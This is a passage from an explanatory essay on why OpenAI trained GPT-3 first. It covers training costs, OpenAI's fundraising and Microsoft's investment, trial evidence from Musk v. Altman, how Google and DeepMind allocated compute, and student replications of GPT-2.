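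Together, the two returns indicate that OpenAI shifted towards language after GPT-2, but they don't show how complete the shift was. Their lists of achievements reflect which work OpenAI was proudest of, which may not be the work that used most of its machines. The much larger team behind GPT-3 is further evidence of a shift, but no public accounts show what share of OpenAI's compute went to language in 2019 or 2020.

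Lambda's estimate of $4.6 million is 15% of OpenAI's 2018 cloud bill, or 55 days of spending. If the bill kept more than tripling each year, as it had in the previous two, GPT-3's final run would have been a smaller share of the annual total, perhaps 5% or less. On paper, OpenAI could have paid for a run of this size out of its 2018 budget by giving up about two months of its other cloud computing, which complicates the explanation based on capital.

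In practice, OpenAI had little money to spare. The nonprofit ended 2018 with $18.9 million in cash, but its debts and other obligations left net assets of only $2.2 million, less than the lowest estimate of GPT-3's cost. Its income for the year was just under $50 million, nearly all of it donations, and OpenAI's *Supplemental Information to Form 990 or 990-EZ* explains that $20 million of this was a gift that a donor had pledged the year before. OpenAI could afford one GPT-3 if everything went well, but it could not plan on a series of ever larger models without a new source of money.

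### Trial runs, salaries and other projects

The price of the final training run leaves out much of what OpenAI spent on each model. The easiest part to add is the cost of training the smaller versions. The four GPT-2 models had 2.7 billion parameters in total, so if each was trained on the same amount of text, training all four took about 1.8 times as much compute as training the largest alone. At the same price per unit of compute, that raises the cost from $43,000 to about $78,000. The seven smaller GPT-3 models added only about 14%, because they were so much smaller than the largest one.

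The computing used in trial runs is harder to estimate. For GPT-1, OpenAI ran most of its experiments on machines with four or eight GPUs and reported very little tuning. The scaling-law experiments were also small compared with GPT-3. A hundred runs the size of the largest would have used about 1,400 petaflop/s-days, less than 40% of GPT-3's total, and most were far smaller.

OpenAI decided not to retrain GPT-3 after finding a bug in its training text, which suggests that it made no complete second attempt. Partial runs that crashed or went wrong could still have used a good deal of compute. Doubling the cost of GPT-3's final run seems a generous way to account for all the other computing behind the work OpenAI published, but this is a guess, and only OpenAI knows how many runs it abandoned.

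Later figures do not establish the multiple either. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $6 billion on compute in 2024, including $1.8 billion on running models for users. That leaves roughly $4 billion for all training and research. The estimate relies partly on company projections for the last three months of the year. More importantly, OpenAI was by then developing many models and products at once, so its 2024 spending is a poor guide to what it spent developing a single model in 2020.

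Salaries make a bigger difference to the cost, especially for the early models. OpenAI's 2018 payroll averaged about $136,000 for each of its 113 employees. This is probably too low for a researcher, since the count includes people who worked there for only part of the year, and the best-paid researcher on the return received nearly $550,000. If each author nevertheless cost $136,000 a year and spent half a year on the work, GPT-1's four authors would have cost about $270,000, some 30 times the price of the final run. GPT-2's six authors would have cost about $410,000, between nine and ten times the price of its run, and GPT-3's 31 authors $2.1 million, less than half the price of its run.

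Like most academic research, GPT-1 and GPT-2 mainly required people's time, and computing was a minor expense. With GPT-3, computing became the largest expense. In 2018, OpenAI could let four or six people pursue a hunch about language without taking much away from anyone else, and the organization did not have to agree that they were right.

That was no longer possible with GPT-3. At Lambda's assumed speed, training it would have taken about 130 days on a thousand V100s used for nothing else. A robotics or games team that needed those GPUs would have had to wait four months, a delay not included in any estimate of GPT-3's cost.

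## How OpenAI raised the money and settled on one project

OpenAI's leaders concluded in 2017 that they needed far more computing power than donations were likely to buy. At the time, they wanted it mainly for a program that played a video game. Microsoft provided the large sum they needed in 2019, by which time its chief executive had decided that OpenAI's work on language models was more promising than the alternatives.

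Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's co-founders, filed against the company in 2024. The case made public emails between the founders, a private journal and Microsoft's internal messages. Several witnesses had fortunes at stake, so what people wrote in 2017 and 2018 is better evidence than what they told a jury in 2026. But the emails are also a selection, because each side's lawyers picked exhibits that helped them.

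### Why donations looked too small

When OpenAI started as a nonprofit in December 2015, co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman planned to raise $100 million. Elon Musk urged them to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others did not give. According to OpenAI, the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. Musk testified that he contributed $38 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026).

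Cloud companies helped with discounts. GeekWire found in the court filings that Amazon's first deal gave OpenAI $50 million of computing for $10 million. In September 2016 Microsoft offered computing worth $60 million at list prices for $10 million. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes the term sheet and Musk's complaint that a clause about promoting Microsoft's products made him feel "nauseous". Microsoft dropped the clause and offered $50 million of computing.

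At that stage the founders did not think hardware was holding them back. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, told Musk in February 2016 that good ideas from top people mattered more than massive clusters. By June 2017 he had changed his mind, and explained why in an email that OpenAI (2024) later published. A laboratory can use its machines to run one big experiment quickly or many small ones at the same time. Until shortly before then, it had been hard to spread a single experiment over many machines, so Google's huge clusters only let the company run more experiments. Sutskever thought this was a minor advantage, and a university laboratory could still compete. Then several research groups worked out how to combine hundreds of GPUs and ordinary processors, so an experiment could be 100 times larger than one machine allowed without taking much longer.

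Sutskever credited 95% of progress to big experiments that ran quickly, and estimated that the smallest competitive cluster had become 10 to 100 times larger. He gave no data for either number. But in OpenAI's own work on Dota 2, adding machines had kept making the program better.

A month later he estimated the cost of going from OpenAI's 600 GPUs to the 5,000 it wanted. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, already had about 100,000. The 5,000 GPUs would cost up to $12 million to buy and another $5 million to $6 million to run for a year, in total around 60% of everything OpenAI spent in 2017. Donors might have stretched to cover that, but later years would be harder because Sutskever expected hardware spending to grow exponentially. He thought the total might stay below $10 billion by the time OpenAI reached its goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system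 that could do most human work.

That summer Musk and Altman asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, for 10,000 servers with the latest GPUs to train OpenAI's Dota program. Microsoft's cloud executives worked out the cost and refused. One of them, Jason Zander, agreed that the publicity would help Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, but wrote that he would not "take a complete bath to do it", according to GeekWire. OpenAI took the project to Google.

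The founders never agreed on how much they could raise from donors. In September 2017 Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, passed on their estimates. Brockman and Sutskever believed that a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars. Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions, though he mentioned a funder who might give about $100 million if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. In January 2018 Brockman reported that wealthy people were willing to donate and that there was a "very large appetite for investments".

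GPT-3's final training run cost $3 million to $9 million, which even Altman's cautious figure would have covered. The emails show that the founders were planning for costs a thousand times higher and expected investors to pay more of them than donors would, but not that a nonprofit could never have trained GPT-3. At the trial, Musk's lawyer challenged this expectation about donors by asking Altman whether he knew that Stanford University had recently raised over $3 billion in a year. Altman said he was not familiar with that, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. A young laboratory would find it hard to raise as much, since Stanford had had more than a century to find its donors.

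### The for-profit company that never started

In July 2017 Brockman met Musk to discuss a merger with Cerebras, a start-up designing an AI chip. During the conversation, Musk said that a nonprofit had been the right legal form for OpenAI at the beginning but might no longer be, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. In August, after OpenAI's program beat the best human players at the one-on-one version of Dota, Musk wrote that it was time for the next step. Brockman and Sutskever wanted to raise well over $100 million at once, because they thought the data centre alone would cost that much. Zilis suggested to Musk that a first round of $200 million to $1 billion would satisfy the two men.

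The talks failed over control. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, the post of chief executive, and the right to appoint four directors, while the other three founders would have one seat each. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman told him that they feared he would keep absolute control if the company came close to AGI. In the same email they questioned Altman's motives and asked why he cared so much about the title of chief executive. Musk answered within minutes that discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying.

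Musk remembers the episode differently. He testified that his majority would have shrunk as other investors joined, and that the other founders had broken an agreement because they wanted as many shares as possible for themselves. Brockman's journal partly supports this. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI cofounder's journal seemingly outlines plot with Altman to oust Musk* quotes him calling the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon". According to KTVU, the same entry, from August 2017, also mentioned a personal gain of $1 billion. In the September email, he and Sutskever also admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return within two or three years drive their decisions. OpenAI did need computing power, but the founders also had personal reasons to prefer a company.

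OpenAI's lawyer said at the trial that Musk had ended his quarterly donations of $5 million in May 2017, before the talks began. Those donations came to $20 million a year, about 70% of what OpenAI spent in 2017.

Over the winter the founders looked for other sources of money. They considered an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public, but members of the safety team worried about its side effects and Musk refused to support it. Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Musk's car company, Tesla, wrote in January 2018 that OpenAI was "burning cash" and could not reach Google's scale. He put DeepMind's 2016 operating costs, excluding computing, at around $250 million, nearly nine times what OpenAI spent in total in 2017. He proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla and funding its research from car sales.

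According to OpenAI, moving to Tesla would have meant an immediate budget of a billion dollars, but its staff did not want to go. Brockman testified that he feared Tesla would move the researchers onto its driver-assistance software. If that is right, OpenAI turned down more than enough capital for GPT-3 partly because somebody else would have decided what the researchers worked on. Musk resigned as co-chair in February 2018 and told the staff that he would pursue AI at Tesla.

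### The capped-profit company

By March 2018 Altman was working on an alternative. Four or five large corporations had shown interest in investing for a return of at most 50 times their money. A year later this idea became OpenAI LP, a capped-profit company that limited the first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in. An investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. Employees could also hold stakes, which helped OpenAI compete with companies that paid researchers in shares.

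Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could own stakes in the new company, and those who did could not vote where the investors' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission. Investors signed an agreement that OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles, took priority over their returns. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, wrote in July 2019 that the cap on returns was larger than 90% of public companies, and doubted that it was "terribly constraining".

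OpenAI gave much the same reason for the change each time. In a draft of the announcement, which Altman sent to Musk on 6 March 2019, OpenAI wrote, "We haven't been able to raise that much money as a nonprofit". In the published version, it said more diplomatically that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, that it had decided to grow much faster than planned, and that no existing legal structure struck the right balance between raising capital and serving the mission. In its tax return for 2020, OpenAI described the company's purpose as helping to "rapidly scale investments in compute and talent". Microsoft and other backers were not willing to donate billions, as Fortune (2025) reported, so OpenAI could get their money only by offering some form of investment.

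OpenAI needed the money soon. Altman had told Musk in December 2018 that OpenAI had enough for about two years, even if it grew aggressively. But the nonprofit's cash at the end of that month would have lasted between four and five months at its 2018 rate of spending. Altman was presumably counting on the new investors. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified at the trial that he had learned in late 2018 that OpenAI was raising $500 million, according to GeekWire. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla led the first round. When Altman sent Musk the draft, he mentioned that a multibillion-dollar investment was already under discussion.

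### The GPT-2 demonstration and Microsoft's $1 billion

Microsoft had shown little enthusiasm for OpenAI a year earlier. In the emails of early 2018, Scott complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Harry Shum, who ran Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI and seen no immediate breakthrough. Eric Horvitz, another senior scientist, suspected that OpenAI wanted its Dota program to show how AI could crush people. He would have preferred a project that helped people.

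By June 2019 Scott had studied how Google trained its models and had told Nadella and Bill Gates that the gap between Google and Microsoft left him "very, very worried". He and Hood then asked Microsoft's board to approve $1 billion for OpenAI. They argued that Microsoft lacked the experience and people to build its own programme quickly. Azure also needed a customer whose work was demanding enough to show Microsoft what machines to build, a role Google's own researchers already filled for Google. Gates would have preferred Microsoft to do the work itself. Nadella testified that he and Scott decided to invest because they found OpenAI's focus on Transformers and large language models more promising than other approaches.

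GPT-2 was the obvious evidence for that direction. David Luan, then OpenAI's vice president of engineering, described the final pitch in the Latent Space podcast interview *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*. He flew to Seattle with Altman and OpenAI's finance chief to meet Nadella, Scott and Hood. Luan presented the technical slides and then demonstrated a slightly larger version of GPT-2 that OpenAI had finished only a day or two before. He had prepared examples that worked, but he knew he would have to let the Microsoft executives type whatever they liked. He stayed up all night worrying because a new version of a model can respond quite differently from the last one.

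GPT-2 probably gave Microsoft's executives something to try for themselves and supported their decision to invest. Nadella says he made that decision on the strength of OpenAI's language research. The podcast's hosts write that the demonstration led to the investment, but Luan himself claims less, even though he had reason to remember his part favorably. Microsoft would have had strong reasons to invest without any demonstration. Scott feared Google, and Hood expected that, if OpenAI succeeded, Azure revenue would be worth far more to Microsoft than the capped return.

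Even so, GPT-2 was a cheap demonstration. It had cost perhaps half a million dollars, including salaries, and Microsoft's investment was about 2,000 times larger. The Dota program had used far more computing than GPT-2, and Microsoft had declined to pay for it in 2017.

In return for its $1 billion, Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and received a licence to sell its technology, with an option to invest a second billion. Microsoft supplied 85% of the capital from OpenAI's outside partners, which gave it an effective veto over mergers and changes to the company's structure. That share implies that the other partners had put in roughly $180 million, enough to pay for GPT-3's final run about twenty times over, even at the highest rental estimate, but perhaps not for a series of larger models and a data centre to train them.

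In July 2019 Microsoft and OpenAI declined to say how much of the $1 billion investment was cash and how much was computing. That October Altman called it "cash" and denied that it consisted of Azure credits, Vanian reported. Fortune (2019) had also described a cash investment, some of which might return to Microsoft when OpenAI bought cloud services. Nadella told the *New York Times* that Microsoft might pay the sum out over a decade or more, according to *Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI*, an online summary of the news. But two people familiar with the deal later told Fortune (2023) that much of the value of this first investment had come as Azure computing.

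These accounts are compatible if Microsoft paid in instalments and OpenAI spent most of the money on Azure, where it had agreed to run all its projects. The exact split is unknown, but it hardly mattered for GPT-3 because OpenAI needed computers more than cash. Scott testified that the two companies built their first AI supercomputer within six months of the deal and that OpenAI used it to train GPT-3.

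Nadella testified that Microsoft could not build separate supercomputers for OpenAI and itself, and had to divert scarce machines from its own AI teams, according to GeekWire. So the concentration of computing behind OpenAI's models began with a decision at Microsoft, before OpenAI assigned any GPUs.

### How OpenAI chose its projects

At first, OpenAI worked much like other research laboratories, with small groups of researchers following their own ideas. Within days of Luan joining as roughly the 30th employee, Brockman and Sutskever asked him to take over managing the staff who reported to them. He had trouble explaining to recruits how OpenAI differed from a smaller Google Brain. His answer was to leave some room for researchers' own projects but focus the company on a few "giant swings and bets". The leaders would pick a scientific result they wanted to demonstrate, then put in whatever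 it took to reach it, whether or not the method was new.

Luan compares a research leader to an investor managing a portfolio. The leader persuades talented people to gather around a few good ideas, then moves people and machines towards the ones that begin to work and starts to disband the other projects. Luan, who later led language-model research at Google, says that nobody there did this. In his account, the authority to concentrate compute rested partly on persuasion but also included the power to close projects.

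OpenAI had first worked this way on Dota. In his June 2017 email, Sutskever expected that winning the full five-player game would require fewer experiments, each at least ten times larger. Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI's leaders neither encouraged researchers to write papers nor measured success by how many were accepted. When GPT-2's results suggested that a much larger language model would be worth training, OpenAI already had experience running one big project on many machines.

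In December 2018, just before that, Altman sent Musk an update on what the company expected to work on. He began with a last Dota tournament, planned for early 2019. After it, OpenAI would consider that line of research complete, and only some of the team would continue, using a different method. He listed demonstrations of the robot hand next. Language came third, with "fast progress" and the hope of generating short stories and good dialogue within a year. OpenAI's leaders clearly had not settled on language by then, but they planned to end the project that used the most compute, which would free people and machines for something else.

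There is much less evidence about how they chose GPT-3 for that place. *OpenAI Email Archives* has no messages between March 2019 and October 2022, the period in which OpenAI planned, trained and released the model. Luan recalls that everyone was excited after GPT-2 and that OpenAI then scaled up, but he describes the general method, not the decision. It is unclear from his account which proposals lost, who objected or how many GPUs other teams gave up. His explanation of OpenAI's success also flatters the people who ran it, himself included. Still, it fits OpenAI's tax returns, where GPT-3 had replaced Dota and the robot hand by 2020.

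### The trial

Musk argued that Altman and Brockman had taken a charity's money and used it to make themselves rich, with Microsoft's help. He sought up to $134 billion in damages and wanted both men removed from their posts. OpenAI's lawyers answered that he had attached no conditions to his gifts and had himself wanted a for-profit company in 2017, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) reported.

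After three weeks of testimony, the jury in Oakland, California, took about two hours on 18 May 2026 to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose, as Fortune (2026) noted, so the trial did not resolve whether OpenAI could have raised enough money as a nonprofit. Musk said he would appeal.

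Brockman told the jury that Musk had called a predecessor of ChatGPT "stupid" and had told the researchers that "kids on the internet" could do better, according to Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Says Musk’s Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026). Brockman said this made the founders doubt that Musk had the patience to run the company. But Brockman was a defendant with a stake in OpenAI worth about $30 billion, he was describing a conversation from almost a decade earlier, and it helped his case to show Musk as a poor judge of AI. Musk had left the board four months before OpenAI released GPT-1, so the program he criticized was probably an earlier one.

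If Brockman's memory is accurate, Musk failed to see the promise of one chatbot. But Musk had no doubt that AI needed enormous resources. In December 2018, two months before GPT-2, he wrote to the other founders that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

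## Why Google and DeepMind did not train such a model first

Google Brain and DeepMind could both have afforded to train GPT-3. In 2017 Ilya Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 GPUs and OpenAI had 600. Google also designed its own chips, and its researchers had invented the Transformer. DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, had chosen Google mainly because it promised enough computing power, according to *Book review*, an online review of Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. But Brain had trouble assigning enough chips to one model, and DeepMind, which could do that, did not expect much progress from language models.

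### The market for chips at Google Brain

David Luan, who ran engineering at OpenAI and then led Google's work on large language models for about a year, told Latent Space that Google Brain allocated its chips through a market. Each researcher received credits to spend on chips, whose price rose and fell with demand. One person's credits covered only a modest experiment, so anyone who wanted to run a giant job first had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to go without chips.

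A market in which researchers spend credits on chips suits a laboratory with many small ideas, because nobody needs a manager's permission to try one, but it works badly for a single large idea. A researcher who wants a big share of the chips drives up the price. Colleagues who give their credits to a run lasting months also give up months of their own experiments, in return for a place in a long list of authors, and any of the twenty people asked can refuse.

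A Google researcher could conceivably persuade twenty people, but had to win over peers one at a time, without the power OpenAI's leaders had to assign staff and computers.

While OpenAI was scaling up GPT-3, Luan woke up every day worried that Google would finish first. Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, had already said in a talk that he wanted a model with a trillion parameters. Luan thinks that if Google had given Shazeer half of its TPUs, "they would have destroyed us".

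In a Bloomberg article carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026), two former Google researchers, Andrew Dai and Anna Goldie, confirm that the market existed and compare its changing prices to those of a stock market. Goldie remembers teams pooling their credits and people using a teammate's share while that teammate was asleep or on holiday. She liked the system and thought it brought people together. Neither repeats Luan's figure of 19 or 20 colleagues, for which he is the only source.

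Jeff Dean, who built up Google's work on neural networks, said in a later interview with Latent Space that he would "somewhat agree" with Luan's explanation. Dean had written a one-page memo calling it stupid to split Google's computing power and best people among separate language and image projects at Brain, elsewhere in Google Research and at DeepMind. The memo led to Gemini, the single model that Google now builds.

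Luan's and Dean's accounts are good evidence of how Google divided its chips, but weaker evidence of what stopped it in 2019, when work on a rival to GPT-3 would have had to start. Luan was still at OpenAI during GPT-3's training and saw Brain's market first-hand only afterwards. Two of the projects Dean mentions, Chinchilla and Flamingo, came out in 2022.

### How close Google and others came

The market seems to have been less of an obstacle than Luan makes it sound, since Google gave two of its own models far more compute than GPT-2 had needed. Several companies also trained language models larger than GPT-2 before GPT-3 appeared.

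| Model | Company | Announced | Parameters | Training compute (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | about 36 |
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | August 2019 | 8.3 billion | – |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion | 382 |
| Meena | Google | January 2020 | 2.6 billion | about 1,250 |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion | – |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 3,640 |

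The figure for T5 comes from the appendix to the GPT-3 paper, where OpenAI worked out the training compute of both models. T5 read a trillion tokens, more than three times as many as GPT-3. But half of its parameters process the input text and the other half produce the output, so each token passes through only half the model. That lowers the work from six FLOP per parameter per token to three:

T5: 3 × 11 billion × 1 trillion = 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP

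Training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, 9.5 times as much as Google's T5, although GPT-3 had 16 times as many parameters. T5 took at least ten times as much as GPT-2, which put Google ahead of anything OpenAI had published by the autumn of 2019. At the price per unit of compute in Lambda's estimate for GPT-3, T5's final run would have cost about half a million dollars.

Meena, a chatbot, is the more surprising case. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020) reports that Google trained it for 30 days on a full TPU v3 Pod, which has 2,048 processor cores. Each chip has two cores, so the pod had 1,024 chips and could do at most about 126 × 10^15 operations a second. If it achieved a third of that, the usual assumption for these models, the training came to about 1,250 petaflop/s-days, or a third of GPT-3's total. (Counting six operations per parameter for each of the 10 trillion training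 tokens gives about 1,800, which is probably too high because Meena, like T5, did not pass every token through every parameter.) At the same speed, the pod could have trained GPT-3 in about three months.

Google had therefore committed a very large machine to one language model for a month. The Meena team used it to train a small model on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times. OpenAI's scaling laws, published the same month as Meena, implied an optimal size of more than 100 billion parameters for that much compute. Even DeepMind's later correction implied about 30 billion, more than ten times Meena's size. The team may have wanted a small model because a chatbot with many users has to be cheap to run. By January 2020 Google could concentrate computing on language when it chose to, but it had not decided that training a larger model was the best use of that computing.

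Other companies were also building larger language models. Nvidia developed Megatron-LM partly to show how to spread a large model over many GPUs, and Microsoft's Turing-NLG was twice as large. Facebook's chatbot Blender, which *A Roadmap for Big Model* (2022) lists at 9.4 billion parameters, came out a month before the GPT-3 paper. These models raised the record for model size modestly or stayed below it, whereas OpenAI increased it tenfold in one step.

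### Fear of releasing a chatbot

In Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, admits that Google did not take the Transformer seriously enough or invest enough in scaling it up. He adds that the company was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things".

This fear better explains why Google did not release its models to the public than why it did not train larger ones. Google trained Meena but did not release the code, and *A Roadmap for Big Model* complains that no outside group could reproduce the results. Caution may have discouraged larger models indirectly, since a team would find it harder to justify an expensive model that the company was unlikely to release. But OpenAI had also worried about misuse. It held back the largest GPT-2 for months and still went on to train a much larger model.

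Gwern Branwen, who wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis*, thought Google Brain was too practical for such an expensive gamble. He saw its very large models as tools for products such as Google Translate. These models used a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only a small part of the network, so a model can have an enormous number of parameters and still need fairly little compute to run. Google later built one with 1.6 trillion parameters, nine times as many as GPT-3, but the two counts are not comparable because Google's model uses only a small share of its parameters for any given token. Google's work on these models still weakens the claim that nobody there believed in making models larger.

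### What DeepMind expected from language

DeepMind must have had the authority to concentrate compute, because it had already done so. *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives OpenAI's estimate of the compute used for AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 program that taught itself the board game Go, as 1,860 petaflop/s-days. That is about half of what GPT-3 used three years later. DeepMind was also run more from the top than Google Brain was, and Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on its Go programs, told Bloomberg's reporter that he had ample computing power, according to Advisor Perspectives.

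In *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, former DeepMind researcher Jonathan Godwin assumes that the laboratory had the skill and resources to do so, and blames its culture. DeepMind's major projects each had a target, such as beating a Go champion or predicting the shape of a protein. GPT-3 had no clear measure of success, and nobody could say how long it would have to train to succeed. A laboratory that prized papers in *Nature* and *Science* was unlikely to spend heavily on a project with no clear prospect of publication in either.

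Godwin also thinks academic researchers undervalued engineering and OpenAI did not. He points out that comparatively few of GPT-3's authors had the usual elite background in machine learning research. Mallaby's biography supports him here. In a passage that *Book review* quotes, Hassabis and his colleagues dismiss OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence".

Godwin's point about targets mostly holds. OpenAI could forecast GPT-3's loss, which gave it a number to aim at, but no particular loss would have counted as a victory the way beating a champion did. His point about engineering is harder to accept as it stands. DeepMind's game-playing programs also took a great deal of engineering, which the laboratory paid for because it believed in the goal.

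In Branwen's view, DeepMind thought it would reach general intelligence by working out the brain's abilities one at a time, finding the right algorithm for each and then combining them. It was willing to spend heavily on scale once it had a method that worked for a hard problem, as it did with Go, but it did not expect a simple text predictor to gain new abilities just by growing. Because Google funded DeepMind, the lab also had no need to stake everything on one idea. OpenAI could not hope to beat DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach, so it had more reason to gamble on a different one.

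Branwen was an outsider inferring motives from published research, but Hassabis has since confirmed much of this. DeepMind's founding business plan called it a mistake to think that "language is intelligence expressed", according to an extract in UX Magazine from Mallaby's biography. Hassabis believed that a machine had to act in the world, or in a simulated one, to understand what words referred to, since someone who had only read about a glass would not know what it weighed. He now says he misjudged this, because language carries more knowledge of the physical world than he thought. He had also expected the internet to hold many orders of magnitude too little text to capture human behaviour, and was surprised when a few trillion tokens covered most of it.

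The business plan is the best evidence because DeepMind wrote it about a decade before GPT-3, so it cannot be an after-the-fact excuse. It also helps explain DeepMind's commitment to reinforcement learning. OpenAI shared that commitment in 2018, so it alone does not explain why the two laboratories later took different approaches. But OpenAI was ready to end its Dota work, while DeepMind kept succeeding with its own methods and so had less reason to doubt them.

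### How long OpenAI's lead lasted

AI21 Labs was the first company outside OpenAI to offer a comparable model in English. It released Jurassic-1 in August 2021, fifteen months after the GPT-3 paper. Microsoft and Nvidia followed in October with their joint model. On 8 December, Rae, Irving and Weidinger (2021) announced DeepMind's Gopher in *Language modelling at scale*. Gopher beat the previous best results on 100 of 124 tests (InfoQ, 2022). Google described LaMDA, a chatbot model with 137 billion parameters, in January 2022 and the 540-billion-parameter PaLM that April. By these public dates, OpenAI led DeepMind by a year and a half and Google by somewhat longer.

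DeepMind was less far behind OpenAI in ability than in publication. It had trained Gopher by the end of 2020, about seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3, but kept it private for almost a year. Training Gopher took about 5,800 petaflop/s-days, 1.6 times as much computation as GPT-3. DeepMind already had the money and the people to build such a model, and GPT-3 had probably given it a reason to try.

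Even then, DeepMind did not fully adopt OpenAI's view. Oriol Vinyals, who worked on Gopher, called language and scale "part of a broader portfolio of approaches" (Kahn, 2021, *DeepMind debuts massive language A.I. that approaches human-level reading comprehension*). DeepMind had no plans to sell Gopher.

After ChatGPT, Google went further and merged Brain and DeepMind in 2023. According to Advisor Perspectives, Dai told Bloomberg's reporter that a large training run in 2024 forced some research projects to pause for about a quarter, and that some people abandoned their work. Google's leaders were now using the power that Luan had found missing, but this held back other research, later including Dai's own. In 2025 he wanted to improve how models understand pictures, concluded that he would never get enough chips for it at Google, and left to start a company. Under the old market, he could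 at least have bought chip time for a small trial.

Google and DeepMind could each have paid to train GPT-3 in 2019, but neither did, so capital was not enough. DeepMind lacked belief in language models. Some people at Google Brain believed in them but could not direct most of the chips, and the team that did get a whole pod for a month chose to train a small model.

This comparison cannot show that money was unimportant, because it includes only organisations that had plenty of it. Every near rival in the table came from a large company, and OpenAI relied on Microsoft's machines. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Sam Altman has argued that having less compute than its rivals kept OpenAI "small and focused". Having less compute may well have helped OpenAI choose a project, but only because it could still get 3,640 petaflop/s-days for the one it chose.

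## Whether a university could have trained GPT-3

OpenAI had less compute than Google, but university laboratories had far less than either. A professor who wanted to build a GPT model might have lacked the money, a large enough machine, engineers who could run it, or permission to use a shared machine for one long job. A university could have overcome these obstacles for GPT-1 and GPT-2, and two master's students copied GPT-2 within six months. For GPT-3, the United States already had a large enough public supercomputer, and professors could apply for free time on it. But hardly anyone at a university had the software or experience to train so large a model, and reviewers might not have granted the time.

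### What a research grant could buy

In 2018 the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of academic computer science, offered up to $500,000 over three years for a small project in the field and up to $1.2 million over four years for a medium one. Most of that money pays for doctoral students, part of the professor's salary and the university's overheads.

| Model | Final training run at rental prices | Compared with a $500,000 grant |
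|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | about $8,600 | 2% |
| GPT-2 | about $43,000 | 9% |
| GPT-3 | $3 million to $9 million | 6 to 18 times as much |

Almost any funded laboratory could have afforded to train GPT-1, and many already owned a machine with eight GPUs. Training GPT-2 would have cost about a quarter of a small grant's annual budget. That is a lot to risk on one experiment, but a determined professor could have done it.

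An ordinary grant could not have paid for GPT-3, though universities did receive larger ones. In August 2020 NSF announced its first AI research institutes, with about $20 million each over five years. On Lambda's estimate of $4.6 million, GPT-3's final run would have cost slightly more than one institute's annual budget. That budget was meant for dozens of researchers at several universities, and spending it on one model would have left the others without funds for a year.

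These comparisons are based on the market price, but universities often do not pay that price for large computing jobs. The two best-known attempts to replicate GPT-2 both ran on chips that Google lent for free.

### Two copies of GPT-2

OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2 in February 2019, counting on the model being hard to copy. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models, set out to show that it was not hard to copy, and published their own version that August.

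Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and recommended, kept the English text and removed near-duplicates. They adapted their training code from Grover, a model of the same size that researchers in Seattle had built to study machine-written news, and changed few of its settings. *OpenGPT-2* puts the value of the computing at about $50,000, close to Karpathy's estimate for the original GPT-2. Google supplied the computing through the TensorFlow Research Cloud, a programme that lends its TPU chips to researchers.

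The copy's perplexity, the usual measure of a language model, was similar to GPT-2's on most of the text collections the students tried. The comparison is loose because OpenAI had not published its training text, and the students had repeatedly asked how it tested the model without getting a useful answer.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, had tried the same thing a few months earlier, with less success. He had never used a Transformer or a TPU. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) estimates that he spent 200 hours on the project, mostly in April and May, and €600 to €800 of his own money on preparing the text and testing the code. He lost hours because Google's documentation described a way to link several TPUs that had never been implemented. He also had to replace OpenAI's method of adjusting the parameters with one that needed less memory.

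Google lent Leahy a machine with 512 TPU cores for about a week. That is 64 of the four-chip boards in Karpathy's estimate, so at list price the week would have cost

64 × 168 hours × $8 = $86,016.

Leahy got access without a formal application, by mentioning to the programme's staff that he was short of compute. His post links to samples of the model's writing but gives no test scores. He later warned users of his code that he had not been able to match the original model's full performance.

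The machine that Google lent an undergraduate for a week was a quarter of the pod on which Google trained Meena. At the speed assumed for Meena, it would have needed about a year to train GPT-3. Borrowing it for that long, with no guarantee of a result, would have been a much larger request.

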